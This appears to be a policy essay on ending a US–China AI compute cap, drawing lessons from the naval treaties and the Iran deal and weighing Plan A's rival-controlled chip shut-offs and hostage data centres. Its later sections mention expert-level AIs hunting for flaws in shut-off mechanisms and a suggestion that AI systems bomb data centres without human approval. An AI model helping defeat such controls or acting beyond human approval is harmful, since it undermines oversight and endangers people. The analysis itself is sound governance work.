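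Preparation on this scale is also hard to hide. Satellite images can show power lines and factory halls, and suppliers know who is buying equipment. But seeing a factory does not reveal what it will make in three years, and the US knows little about China's compute today. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* offers only the hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate. A cap that required each country to declare its chips would improve that knowledge and give Washington more warning of a build-up than it has now.

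Beijing also has reason to fear what happens when a cap expires. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a strategy in Washington that combines export controls with an expansion of American compute, to widen the gap with China as much as possible and reach human-level AI first. A Chinese planner who read this would expect American companies to resume that expansion as soon as any cap expired, with $650 billion a year to spend.

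Chinese officials and state media talk much more about the controls China faces now than about what would follow a cap. McGuire reports that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called American export controls the biggest constraint on Chinese AI. He also cites leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and who believe that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Someone who thinks this way would expect the United States to exploit a treaty. McGuire's account is an American critic's summary of Chinese military writing, so it is weaker evidence than the writing itself.

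Some Chinese commentary is more confident. Ma's article in the Global Times highlights Huawei's announcement that its next AI processor would be ready in early 2027, nine months ahead of plan, with new ones every year until 2029. Beijing should want a short cap if it believes this coverage, but a long freeze if it believes Epoch AI's estimates. Each government can sincerely fear a build-up by the other, because it sees its own shortages more clearly than its rival's.

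### What happened when the naval limits ended

The closest historical test of this fear is the end of the limits on battleships in 1936. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships and 135,000 tons of aircraft carriers each. Japan was allowed 315,000 and 81,000 tons, a ratio of 5 to 3 in both categories. The treaty also barred signatories from starting new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended this ban to the end of 1936 and added limits on smaller warships.

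Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had accepted the ratio because he knew Japan could not win a building race against the United States. By 1934 his successors saw the ratio as a humiliation. Japan gave its two years' notice on December 29, 1934, so the Washington treaty ended on December 31, 1936, the earliest date Article XXIII allowed. The London treaty's limits ended the same day under that treaty's own terms.

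The Japanese navy used its last treaty years much as Americans fear China would use a cap. It built submarine tenders that shipyards could quickly convert into aircraft carriers. It gave its Mogami-class cruisers 6.1-inch guns, which put them in the treaty's light category, but designed the ships to take 8-inch guns later. After the limits ended, it carried out both conversions. In 1934, designers also began work on the Yamato, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The treaty limits were 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. The Kure shipyard began building the ship behind screens in November 1937, and American intelligence still underestimated its guns when war broke out four years later.

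By the early 1930s the United States had not built up to its own treaty limits, partly to save money. In March 1934, nine months before Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, Congress passed the Vinson–Trammell Act, which authorised the navy to build up to those limits. The act put American shipyards back to work while the treaty was still in force, so the United States resumed building battleships quickly. It laid down its first new battleship, the North Carolina, eight days before Japan laid down the Yamato, and the American ship entered service eight months sooner.

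Congress authorised another 20% in 1938, but the much larger American expansion came only after Germany defeated France. Two acts in June and July 1940 increased the authorised fleet again. The July act alone added 1,325,000 tons of warships, more than the entire Japanese navy at the time. The table gives approximate standard tonnages for the largest ships.

| Ships | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
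| Battleships begun after 1936 and completed | 2 ships, 130,000 tons | 10 ships, 400,000 tons |
| Large carriers entering service from 1937 to the attack on Pearl Harbor | 4 ships, 85,000 tons | 4 ships, 75,000 tons |
| Large carriers entering service from then to August 1945 | 7 ships, 190,000 tons | 17 ships, 460,000 tons |

Japan gained on the United States for about five years after the Washington treaty expired. Its fleet rose to around 70% of American tonnage by late 1941, compared with the 60% that the treaty had allowed it in battleships and carriers. But its naval planners calculated that the ratio would fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944 as the ships that Congress had authorised came into service. Japan had ended limits that also bound the United States, which could build several times as much tonnage.

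This history supports the Americans who think that the country with the stronger industry gains from expiry, whatever its rival prepares. It also shows that a government can misjudge its own position badly enough to end a treaty that favours it. But the years before the stronger country pulled ahead were dangerous. Japan's navy expected its strength relative to the American fleet to decline, which was one reason, along with the American oil embargo, that it was willing to fight in 1941 rather than later. If China gained a temporary lead after a compute cap ended and expected the United States to recover, it might also feel pressure to use the lead while it lasted.

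The American recovery was also slow by the standards of AI. Most of the ships ordered in 1940 arrived from 1943 onwards, more than six years after the naval limits ended. The United States could absorb heavy losses in the Pacific in 1941 and 1942 and still win. If a one-year lead in AI proved decisive, having the larger industry in the sixth year after the cap ended would not help.

It is also less obvious today which country has the larger industry. In 1937 the United States made eight or nine times as much steel as Japan. China now makes more than ten times as much steel as the United States, and far more ships, solar panels and batteries. America's advantage is in AI chips, and it shares that advantage with its allies. As long as memory and lithography remain the bottlenecks, the United States has the stronger position, as it did in 1936. Once China can make its own memory and lithography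 machines, a race after the cap expires would depend more on ordinary industrial strength, and China would have the advantage the United States had in 1936.

The United States also has less control over its supplies than it did in the 1940s, when it built its battleships in New York, Philadelphia and Virginia. TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors in AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of American export controls, warns that Beijing might move against the island if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. A conflict there would interrupt an American build-up just as it began, even if American companies had the money and electricity ready.

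## Ending the limits in stages: the lesson of the Iran nuclear deal

A surge after expiry is most dangerous if every limit ends on the same day, because a country that has prepared can use all its new capacity at once. A staged expiry ends different limits on different dates, or raises one limit in steps. The best-known example is the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the other governments lifted sanctions in return.

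### Four end dates in one agreement

Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising the share of the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need uranium enriched to 3–5%, while a bomb needs about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both, so the deal limited how many Iran could run, how far it could enrich and how much enriched uranium it could keep.

The deal's nuclear annex, *Annex I* from the EEAS (the European Union's diplomatic service), gives each measure its own duration. The periods ran from January 2016, when the deal took full effect. The last column of the table gives a possible rough equivalent in a compute cap.

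| Measure | Length | Planned end | Equivalent for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of an old model | 10 years | January 2026 | Limit on the stock of chips |
| Enrichment to 3.67% at most, and a stockpile of 300 kg at most | 15 years | January 2031 | Limit on training runs |
| Surveillance of centrifuge rotors and bellows, and of the machines that make them | 20 years | January 2036 | Monitoring of chip and memory factories |
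| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 | Monitoring of chipmaking equipment |

The limits on centrifuges also loosened gradually. From the end of year 8, Iran could make up to 200 a year of each of two advanced models, but without rotors, the tubes that spin the uranium gas. After year 10 it could make complete machines at the same rate, and would store them under inspectors' monitoring until it needed them. The deal's main text, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (E3/EU+3 and Iran, 2015), describes this as a "gradual evolution" towards an ordinary commercial programme. But a ban on work that could help design a bomb had no end date.

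Some steps depended on a condition as well as a date. The European Union would end a further group of sanctions after eight years, or as soon as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, whichever came first. Iran could earn this relief early but would get it after eight years at the latest. Advocates of a compute cap would probably want a step to wait for both the date and the evidence of safety, but that would let either government hold up the step by disputing the evidence.

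### Why monitoring of production lasted longest

Inspectors can easily count centrifuges at a plant they visit every day, but finding a plant they don't know about is harder. A secret plant would need its own rotors and uranium, so Iran had to declare the specialised machines that make rotors and let inspectors count and number every rotor it had.

This monitoring would have become more useful once the limits ended. A country with 5,000 centrifuges and no right to build more has little innocent reason to order rotor parts, but one that may lawfully run tens of thousands orders them all the time and could divert some to a hidden site. Inspectors who had counted every rotor for 15 years would have a good chance of noticing the diversion. Iran could also accept long monitoring more easily than long limits, because it could expand its program while the inspectors watched.

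The same reasoning applies to chips. While a cap on stocks is in force, a large unexplained order for memory would be suspicious in itself. After the cap ends, such an order would be normal, and only production records would show how fast a country was building and whether every chip had gone where its government claimed.

### The argument about year 13

American critics of the deal focused on what would happen as the limits ended. Before the deal, American intelligence agencies put Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, at two to three months. The negotiators aimed to raise it to at least a year. According to The Times of Israel's *Washington walks back ‘near-zero’ Iran breakout time comment*, the one-year breakout time would last only a decade before some of the restrictions that maintained it began to phase out.

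President Obama acknowledged the problem in an interview with NPR (2015) that April, three months before the final text. He said that by years 13 to 15 Iran might have advanced centrifuges, and breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero". Several Republicans, including House Speaker John Boehner, used the remark to argue against the deal, according to WOSU (2015). A State Department spokesperson then claimed that Obama had been describing a world without a deal, but the transcript does not seem to support that. Obama gave a milder estimate in a second interview in August, quoted by TheBlaze (2015), saying that breakout time would return to roughly its 2015 level, "a matter of months".

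Obama defended the deal by arguing that Iran was already two or three months from having enough uranium for a bomb, and that the deal would give the United States a year's warning for well over a decade. He said that by the end of that period the United States would also know far more about Iran's programme, and a future president would still have every option for stopping it.

The first part of this defence is sound, because the fair comparison is with having no deal, and it applies equally to a compute cap that only postpones a Chinese lead. The claim about future options applies much less well to a cap. The United States could expect to remain far stronger than Iran in year 15, whatever happened to Iran's centrifuges, but it could not expect the same advantage over China. If China had caught up in compute by the time a cap ended, an American president would have fewer options than at the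 start.

### A deal that ended before its sunsets

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, less than two and a half years after the limits took effect, and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. In 2021 it stopped the additional monitoring that the deal required and started enriching uranium to 60%. By September 2025 it held 48 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed, according to France, Germany and Britain (E3, 2025).

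The E3 responded with the "snapback", an unusual provision of the deal that could restore UN sanctions without the agreement of Russia or China. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, any state in the deal could report a serious violation. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief, and if it failed to, the old sanctions returned. A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but under this procedure its veto could only block the resolution continuing the relief.

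The E3 started the process on August 28, 2025. On September 19, four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months, and the sanctions returned on September 27.

The snapback clause was due to expire on October 18, 2025, more than five years before the limits on enrichment. In July the E3 had offered to extend it if Iran resumed talks with the United States, restored inspections and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. Iran did not accept, so the E3 had to trigger snapback before the clause expired or lose the power to do so. A snapback clause in a compute cap should stay in force at least until the final limit it protects ends.

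None of this shows whether the sunsets would have worked. The first nuclear limits were due to loosen in January 2024, and by then the United States had been out of the deal for more than five years and Iran had been violating it for more than four. Critics can cite how fast Iran expanded its nuclear program after 2019 as evidence of what it would have done once the limits ended. Defenders can reply that Iran complied until the United States left. But Iran expanded the program under American sanctions and with much less inspection, whereas the sunsets were designed for normal trade and 20 years of rotor surveillance.

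Long monitoring periods have proved fragile. Iran accepted surveillance until 2036 in return for sanctions relief, but stopped it in 2021 because the relief had ended. New START's inspections also ended before its limits did. A separate monitoring agreement would help, but only partly. Iran's basic inspection agreement with the IAEA remained legally in force, yet Iran suspended cooperation after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 in September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China voting against (Arms Control Association, 2026, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*). In November inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

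### A compute cap that rises in steps

The Iran deal limited one country, while a compute cap would limit two rivals, so the steps for ending it have to be judged by how they affect the gap between the two. Suppose again that the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 4 when the cap is due to end, and that without limits the United States would add 3 units a year and China 9. With a single end date, the gap of 6 units shrinks by 6 a year, so China catches up after one year and then overtakes. The table compares this with four ways of phasing out the cap over three years, after which both countries build freely.

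| Rule during the three years | US stock after three years | Chinese stock after three years | China draws level after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 19 | 31 | 1 year |
| Each adds at most 2 a year | 16 | 10 | 4 years |
| Each adds at most 2, then 4, then 6 | 18 | 16 | 3 years 4 months |
| Each grows by at most 50% a year | 19 | 13.5 | About 3.9 years |
| Both stay under a ceiling of 12, then 14, then 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 months |

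Allowing each country 2 units a year keeps the gap at 6, so China still needs one more year to draw level once the steps end, or four years in all. Freezing both stocks for another three years would give the same result, but steps keep factories and data centre builders in business. If American companies still needed a year to restart, China could add only 2 units in that time and would draw level after three years and eight months. With a single end date, the same delay would let China draw level after eight months.

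Ending the limits in steps also reduces the benefit of preparation, because stored chips go out of date. China's rate of 9 assumes prepared sites and stored chips; without them, its rate in the earlier examples was 5. If China's rate fell back to 5 by the end of the steps, it would need another three years to draw level, or six in all. This is the optimistic case for Washington, because buildings and power lines keep their value and China could go on preparing.

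The rule of 2, then 4, then 6 shortens the delay by eight months in exchange for a more gradual end to the limits. By the third year China is building at two-thirds of its full speed, so Washington can see most of the coming increase while a limit still applies. Like a longer term, though, all these rules favour the slower builder, so the United States would lose part of its lead if it turned out to build faster.

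A limit on training runs can also rise in steps, but the steps need to be small because better training methods multiply their effect. Suppose the limit doubles and methods improve threefold every year. After three years the limit is 8 times higher, but a run at that limit is equivalent to one 216 times the original limit using the original methods. If methods improve tenfold each year, the figure is 8,000.

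### Why Beijing would resist a percentage rule

In this example, a limit of 50% growth a year binds only China, even though the same percentage applies to both countries. In the first year, the United States could add 5 units but wants to add only 3, while China could add 2 but wants to add 9. Over the three years, the rule cuts Chinese building from 27 units to 9.5 and doesn't reduce American building.

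China would draw level about a month sooner under this rule than under the limit of 2 a year, which gives Beijing a slight reason to prefer it. But that depends on the forecast that the United States will add 3 units a year, which could be wrong. If American companies solved their power shortage and grew by the full 50% a year that the rule allows, they would reach nearly 34 units against China's 13.5, and the gap would widen from 6 units to more than 20. A limit of 2 a year would prevent this. Chinese negotiators would also recognise that a percentage rule turns today's inequality into a permanent ratio, much like the naval ratio that Japan came to regard as a humiliation.

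Beijing would probably ask for the same ceiling for both countries, which also sounds fair and would let China catch up with the United States in 11 months. Letting each country add the same amount of compute every year is a middle option. It would slow both countries without preserving the ratio of American to Chinese compute or giving China a right to parity, so it looks like the easiest compromise.

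### Watching the factories after the limits end

Inspectors can check equal additions only by counting new chips, so they would need access to the factories from the first step. In their draft, Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips from production onwards and consider limiting yearly output to prevent a rapid breakout. Each country would keep a register of its larger groups of chips, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

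Ninety days between updates is too long once the limits have ended. With China adding 9 units a year and the United States 3, China would close a quarter of its gap with the United States in that time. Monthly factory figures would be better. They should cover memory and unfinished processors as well as complete chips, because China could stockpile processors while it waited for memory.

Chip factories are harder to monitor than rotor workshops. The same lithography machine can make AI processors one week and phone chips the next, and inspectors with enough access to tell the difference will also see commercial secrets. Much of the production that matters to the United States is in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it does under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Beijing might agree,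 but it would want the same information about Taiwanese factories that Washington received about Chinese ones, and Taiwan might not want to provide it.

Inspectors also need access to undeclared sites. Under the Iran deal, a dispute over access could last at most 24 days, and five of the eight members of a joint commission could settle it, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block an inspection. MIRI's draft provides access within 24 hours, but its executive council must first agree by consensus. If the United States and China were the only council members, the suspected country could refuse. Each government should instead have a fixed number of inspections a year that the other cannot veto.

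### What could snap back

A snapback for compute would restore limits that had been relaxed if one side broke the rules. Restoring the cap itself, the most obvious choice, would stop further building or larger training runs, but it would not remove chips already installed or undo the training of existing models. UN sanctions are easier to restore because they mostly restrict future trade.

The United States could also reimpose export controls. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), a January 2026 US rule could let China buy up to 850,000 H200 chips. If Washington allowed such sales as part of a deal, it could stop them after a violation, though it couldn't recover chips already delivered. China could similarly restrict exports of critical minerals, having suspended some of its controls on them under the trade truce.

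The threat of renewed export controls will probably weaken with time. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, finds that the H200 sales help Chinese developers in the short term but do not seem to change China's drive to make its own chips. Once China can do without American chips, the threat of losing them will no longer deter it. The controls also depend on other countries that supply chips and equipment, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that shared export controls seem hard to protect against a country that later decides to break the agreement.

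### Who could pull the trigger

If either government could trigger the snapback alone, as under the Iran deal, the slower builder could abuse it. In the example, the United States would benefit from restoring the cap on any pretext, because China would lose 9 units of growth a year and the United States only 3. The E3 had no such incentive, since the limits they restored applied to Iran and not to them. But if both governments had to agree, the violator could block the snapback.

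Requiring an independent finding of a violation could avoid both problems. In April 2015 Obama expected the IAEA to identify a violation and a majority of the countries involved to confirm it, but the final text required neither. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that an international AI agency had found compliant, and would stop if a country lost that status. Washington and Beijing would both hesitate to give an agency that much power, but they might let a joint team of inspectors establish the facts and leave the decision to the injured government.

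The treaty must also specify what rights a country keeps after it leaves. In 2020, two years after withdrawing from the Iran deal, the United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Most of the Security Council disagreed, and the sanctions did not return. Iran cited this episode in 2025 when it rejected the European attempt to trigger the snapback, according to Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*.

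Even a valid snapback depends on governments to carry it out. Russia and China maintain that all the UN measures on Iran have ended. In September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the mandate for independent monitoring of the sanctions (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The Security Council had already gone a year without the expert panel meant to do this work, because its members could not agree on whom to appoint. China would be unlikely to cooperate more if the restored measures applied to China itself.

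The Iran deal's dispute process was also slow. In full, it could take 65 days, including 30 at the Security Council, which is long enough to finish a training run far above MIRI's limit. Governments can wait much longer than the rules require. The E3 began the dispute process in January 2020 but did not trigger the snapback for another five and a half years, partly because restoring every sanction at once would have ended what remained of the deal.

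A staged compute cap allows a smaller response that governments might be more willing to use. If inspectors confirmed a serious violation, the other government could immediately freeze both countries' limits at the current step. If the two governments had not settled the matter within 30 days, the limit would drop back one step and would not rise again until both agreed. The Iran snapback exempted contracts that companies had already signed, but a compute cap should not exempt chips that have been ordered but not delivered, because a government planning a violation could then order several years' worth in advance.

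## Limiting preparation and making new compute removable

Even a snapback that worked would leave every installed chip running. To deal with this, drafters could limit what each country prepares while the cap is in force, so that it has less to switch on afterwards, or they could make the chips each country adds under the treaty removable if the treaty fails.

### Stored chips, chipmaking machines and building projects

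A limit on stored chips would directly restrict stockpiling. In the earlier example, China starts with 4 units of compute against America's 10 and overtakes America three years after the cap ends. With 3 more units of chips in storage and buildings ready for them, China would need a year and a half to overtake. If the treaty had limited each country's uninstalled chips to 5% of its working stock, China could have stored only 0.2 units and would have needed 2.9 years.

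Inspectors would struggle to find a hidden store of chips, because stored chips use almost no power, so they would have to track chips from the factory onwards. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes this control over the movement of hardware as one way to verify what AI developers do, alongside changes to chip design. For chips sold before the treaty, *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) reports an estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5%, because most are in enormous data centres and the makers' customer records lead to many of the rest. The missing 1.5% would hardly affect a surge, at 0.15 units out of an American stock of 10, but it could still break a limit on training runs. If a unit is a million H100s, 150,000 hidden chips could pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under four hours.

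Most companies could operate under a 5% rule. If chips last about four years, a country replaces a quarter of them each year, so 5% is about ten weeks' supply. American companies that buy chips before they have a grid connection might sometimes exceed the limit. The rule would burden China more, because its companies store memory and processors as insurance against American export controls. Beijing could fairly ask for guaranteed supplies in return, which would mean the United States selling China the parts it most lacks.

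Chipmaking machines are easier to count than chips because they are bulky, expensive and made by only a handful of suppliers. A ceiling on their number would restrict chips for phones, cars and medical equipment as well as AI chips. Almost all of the burden would fall on China, which needs more machines to replace foreign chips, and Beijing would see the ceiling as American export controls turned into a treaty obligation. A ceiling on each country's yearly output of AI chips, which Scher and colleagues consider, would burden the American side more, because Nvidia's suppliers would have to leave far more capacity idle. A treaty with both ceilings would share the burden more evenly than one with either alone, but it would also give both countries' chip industries a reason to lobby against it.

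Alexander expects new chips to be easy to control because few companies design and make them, and all of those companies are in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. But getting Taiwan to admit Chinese auditors would be harder than this suggests.

Requiring notice of large building projects would burden ordinary industry the least. Each government might have to declare every data centre above 100 megawatts, which is enough to run and cool about 70,000 H100s. A government that wanted to install an extra million H100s would need about 14 sites of that size. It could try to avoid declaring them by building more sites of 90 megawatts each, so the rule would have to count sites that share an owner or a power supply as one. Governments could check the declarations by satellite. The rule would burden China more than the United States, since American companies already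 publicise their projects.

The 1936 London Naval Treaty had a similar notice rule, which required members to describe each new warship to the others at least four months before laying its keel. Four months would be too short for data centres, because the fastest builders have finished one in about that time. A year's notice would give the slower country time to order chips and arrange power. A hard limit on electricity would be far more drastic than notice because it would also restrict steelworks and electric cars, and it is hard to imagine either government agreeing to it.

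Limits on preparation cover only the kinds of preparation that drafters anticipate. The Washington Naval Treaty barred governments from fitting out merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, though it let them strengthen the ships' decks for guns of up to six inches. The ban did not cover Japan's convertible submarine tenders because they were naval vessels.

### The terms of Plan A

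If a treaty can't prevent preparation, it might take away the results. The most detailed design for this is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published on July 9, 2026. It describes an imagined future year by year, which the project offers as a recommendation, not a forecast.

In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to prevent an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors very quickly. Most of the terms concern how fast AI improves and who can see it happening:

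- New chips go only to licensed data centres that both governments can audit.
- Companies publish their AI research, including their training methods.
- Each government regulates its own companies, and both raise a common ceiling on AI capability at the same rate.
- In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work on alignment until around 2040.

Plan A has no fixed ceiling on compute. Most of the progress it allows comes from adding chips, while governments hold back new algorithms. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, countries would trade compute allowances to keep economic growth to one doubling a year, which is slow only by the scenario's standards.

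Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but is not listed as a co-author, gives three reasons why it does not pause AI development for fifty years. The agreement would probably collapse first, as New START and the Iran deal did. A secret project using the untraced 1.5% of chips might also catch up, though the team thinks this would take more than a decade. And better chips and algorithms could eventually let an ordinary university's computers run dangerous AI, at which point inspectors could not find every project. The plan is therefore meant to finish its work within a decade or two.

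Even so, in the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a member of the team put the chance that the deal would dissolve or become significantly degraded by 2040 at about 50%. The same person gave a secret project about a 10% chance of reaching top-expert level undetected by then. If the risk to the deal were the same every year from 2029, it would be about 6% a year, or 27% over the first five years and 47% over the first ten. The treaty therefore needs good arrangements for what happens if it fails.

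### How a rival could remove compute

Under the AI Futures Project's arrangement, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction", each country could destroy the compute that the other had built since the deal began. Each would keep its older compute, or an equal amount, in "cold storage". Kokotajlo says the aim is that "things kind of return to the pre-deal status quo" if the two start racing again.

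One method is a shut-off that the rival controls. American chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. Each chip could leave the factory with a copy of the rival's public key. The rival would sign permissions valid for a fixed time, and the chip would check each signature and stop working if its current permission expired before a new one arrived.

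The length of each permission would be hard to choose. If permissions lasted a day, a brief network failure would do no harm, but a violator could keep computing for up to a day after its rival stopped sending them. Hour-long permissions would stop a violator sooner, but they would also shut down the chips that hospitals and banks used whenever the connection failed for more than an hour.

The other method is to put new data centres where their owner can't defend them. In Plan A, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada. If the deal broke down, China could destroy the American sites, or the Americans could wreck them as they left, without an attack on American soil. Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations when both are sovereign states. Either could refuse, charge heavily, or change its mind after an election. Mongolia also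 has too little power. A million H100s need 1.4 gigawatts, roughly what all the country's power stations can produce, and the scenario needs many times that number of chips.

The monitoring technology is closer to ready than the shut-offs. Alexander says it would take one or two years to prepare devices that could show each side what the other's data centres are doing. According to the Kokotajlo interview, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. On the $650 billion that four American cloud companies planned to spend in 2026, that would be at most $6.5 billion. But Kokotajlo also asks engineers to build and test the verification devices, along with kits that restrict chips to running finished models and auditing tools that protect privacy. The day after the scenario was published, its lead author, Larsen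 (2026), admitted in *Plan A*, a post on further research, that "there's lots of work left to do".

A shut-off mechanism has to keep working on chips that a hostile government has held for years. That government could open the chips, study them and try to disable the mechanism without anyone noticing. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, adds that the government could set millions of expert-level AIs to look for flaws. Forethought suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse to help with such searches, though inspectors would need the same help to find the flaws first.

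Neither country's politics favours such a device today. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chips could be tracked or switched off from abroad. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and should never have any.

Removing chips would also leave the means of making more. If both countries returned to their old stocks in the earlier example, a well-prepared China would still overtake the US after a year. Forethought concludes that the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and the robot-run industry that could quickly rebuild them. Plan A confines both to special zones where the rival could destroy them. By the late 2030s those zones would contain most of the physical economy, so enforcement would mean destroying most of it. MIRI's similarly broad requirement that a departing state dismantle its own chips and factories depends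 on that state complying.

### A faster race than the one postponed

Forethought's main objection to Plan A is that the world keeps adding chips while the deal slows software progress, a buildup Forethought calls dry tinder. By the plan's figures, total compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and roughly another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal failed, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and about 600 times as fast in 2040.

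The table shows how this would affect an explosion that would otherwise have lasted a year. The last column uses Gan's more cautious assumption that a lab needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast.

| Deal fails in | Compute compared with 2030 | Length at the AI Futures Project's estimate | Length at Gan's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 5 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | Under 4 days |

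These figures extrapolate a rule far beyond what anyone has measured, and some steps in research may not speed up with more chips. The growth rates are uncertain too. The plan's range for the years after 2034 implies that compute in 2040 could be from 2,500 to 40,000 times its 2030 level. But even in the mildest of these cases, governments would have much less time to react than without the deal.

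Unused algorithms would also accumulate. Companies could study methods that the governments considered too dangerous to use, and would have to publish them, so a country that broke the deal could adopt them all at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion, and each would have a reason to start one first if it feared that another was about to.

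The AI Futures Project knew about this problem, because Forethought's author raised it in comments on a draft. Its answer is to destroy the new compute, but the share that must be destroyed grows with every year the deal lasts. In 2033, destroying 99% of the world's chips would bring the total back to its 2030 level. In 2040, destroying 99% would still leave 100 times the 2030 level, enough for the fifteen-day explosion. Returning to the 2030 level would then require destroying 99.99%.

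Whether Plan A is still worth trying depends on how dangerous one thinks an ordinary race would be. Suppose the deal has a 50% chance of holding, and a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe in an ordinary race at 50% should prefer the deal unless the faster race after a collapse would be more than 95% likely to end in catastrophe. For someone who puts the ordinary risk at 10%, that threshold is 15%. Forethought makes much the same point, and still describes itself as sympathetic to the plan. Kokotajlo puts the total risk of catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, so the plan would attract only people who think the default is considerably more dangerous than that.

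### Why a government might not press the switch

If the United States broke the deal in 2040, China could destroy the new compute on both sides, or it could leave everything standing and race. Forethought thinks China would be tempted to race. In a nuclear stand-off, fear of retaliation keeps each side from firing, as intended. Under Plan A, the same fear would keep each side from punishing a violation, but the deal depends on their willingness to do so.

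The threatened destruction is meant to deter an American violation, but carrying it out would also leave China worse off relative to the United States. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. The compute in cold storage is still split as it was before the deal, with 80% American and 8% Chinese. Destroying the rest would cut China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth, and the Americans might have copied their best models out of the data centres first.

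The plan fares better if China were the violator, because Washington would recover its old lead in chips by enforcing the deal. But China would keep whatever it had learned from a decade of published research, and probably much of its progress in chipmaking. American companies would also lobby hard against the destruction of their property. Forethought points out that Nvidia has already persuaded Washington to loosen export controls, and the sums at stake here would be vastly larger.

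A government could also press the switch when nobody had cheated. An online critic of the AI Futures Project suggests that Beijing might do so to cripple an American economy that depended more on AI chips than China's did. On the cold-storage figures, Washington would also have a motive, because destruction would restore its lead. Each government would know the other's motive, so in a crisis over Taiwan either might strike, seize its own data centres or disable its shut-offs before the other acted. Friedman calls these sites hostages under "use-it-or-lose-it pressures". Unlike nuclear missiles on submarines, data centres in Mongolia cannot survive an attack, so their owners would have less reason to wait.

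Forethought's proposal would keep all the owner's troops out of the host country. That would make a seizure harder but leave the host with nobody to protect it from the other side.

### False alarms and shared control

The online critic also thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons fails on warning signs. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but the evidence for an intelligence explosion might be a disputed judgement by a panel of experts about what some data centre was training. Suppose a secret explosion has a 1% chance of starting in any year, the monitors would catch 95% of real ones, and they would raise a false alarm in 2% of the other years. Only about one alarm in three would be real. A president would have to decide on those odds whether to destroy much of two economies, and by the late 2030s might have less than a day to make that decision.

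As a possible fix, Forethought mentions letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would deal with hesitation, but at those rates most of the attacks would be on an innocent country. It would also contradict the understanding on human control that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit.

Sharing control among several countries might reduce both kinds of error. Suppose three governments other than the United States held keys to American chips. Each has a 5% chance per year of wrongly withholding its permission, and a 70% chance of withholding it when there is a real violation. If they judge independently, the chance of each error depends greatly on how many governments must withhold permission to stop the chips.

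| Who can stop American chips | Chance of a wrongful stop within ten years | Chance of a stop when a violation is real |
|---|---|---|
| China alone | 40% | 70% |
| Any one of three key-holders | 79% | 97% |
| Any two of three key-holders | 7% | 78% |

Under the two-of-three rule, China could stop American chips only if one other government agreed, and a frightened or bribed Chinese leadership could not keep them running by itself. The governments would all read the same inspectors' reports, so their judgments would not be fully independent and the rule would help less than it would if they were. Choosing the third countries would also be awkward, and the online critic doubts that either great power would give anyone else the deciding vote. Forethought sees a related problem once Europe has its own frontier AI. If some European data centres were within China's reach and others within America's,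 Washington would be relying on Beijing to help contain Europe.

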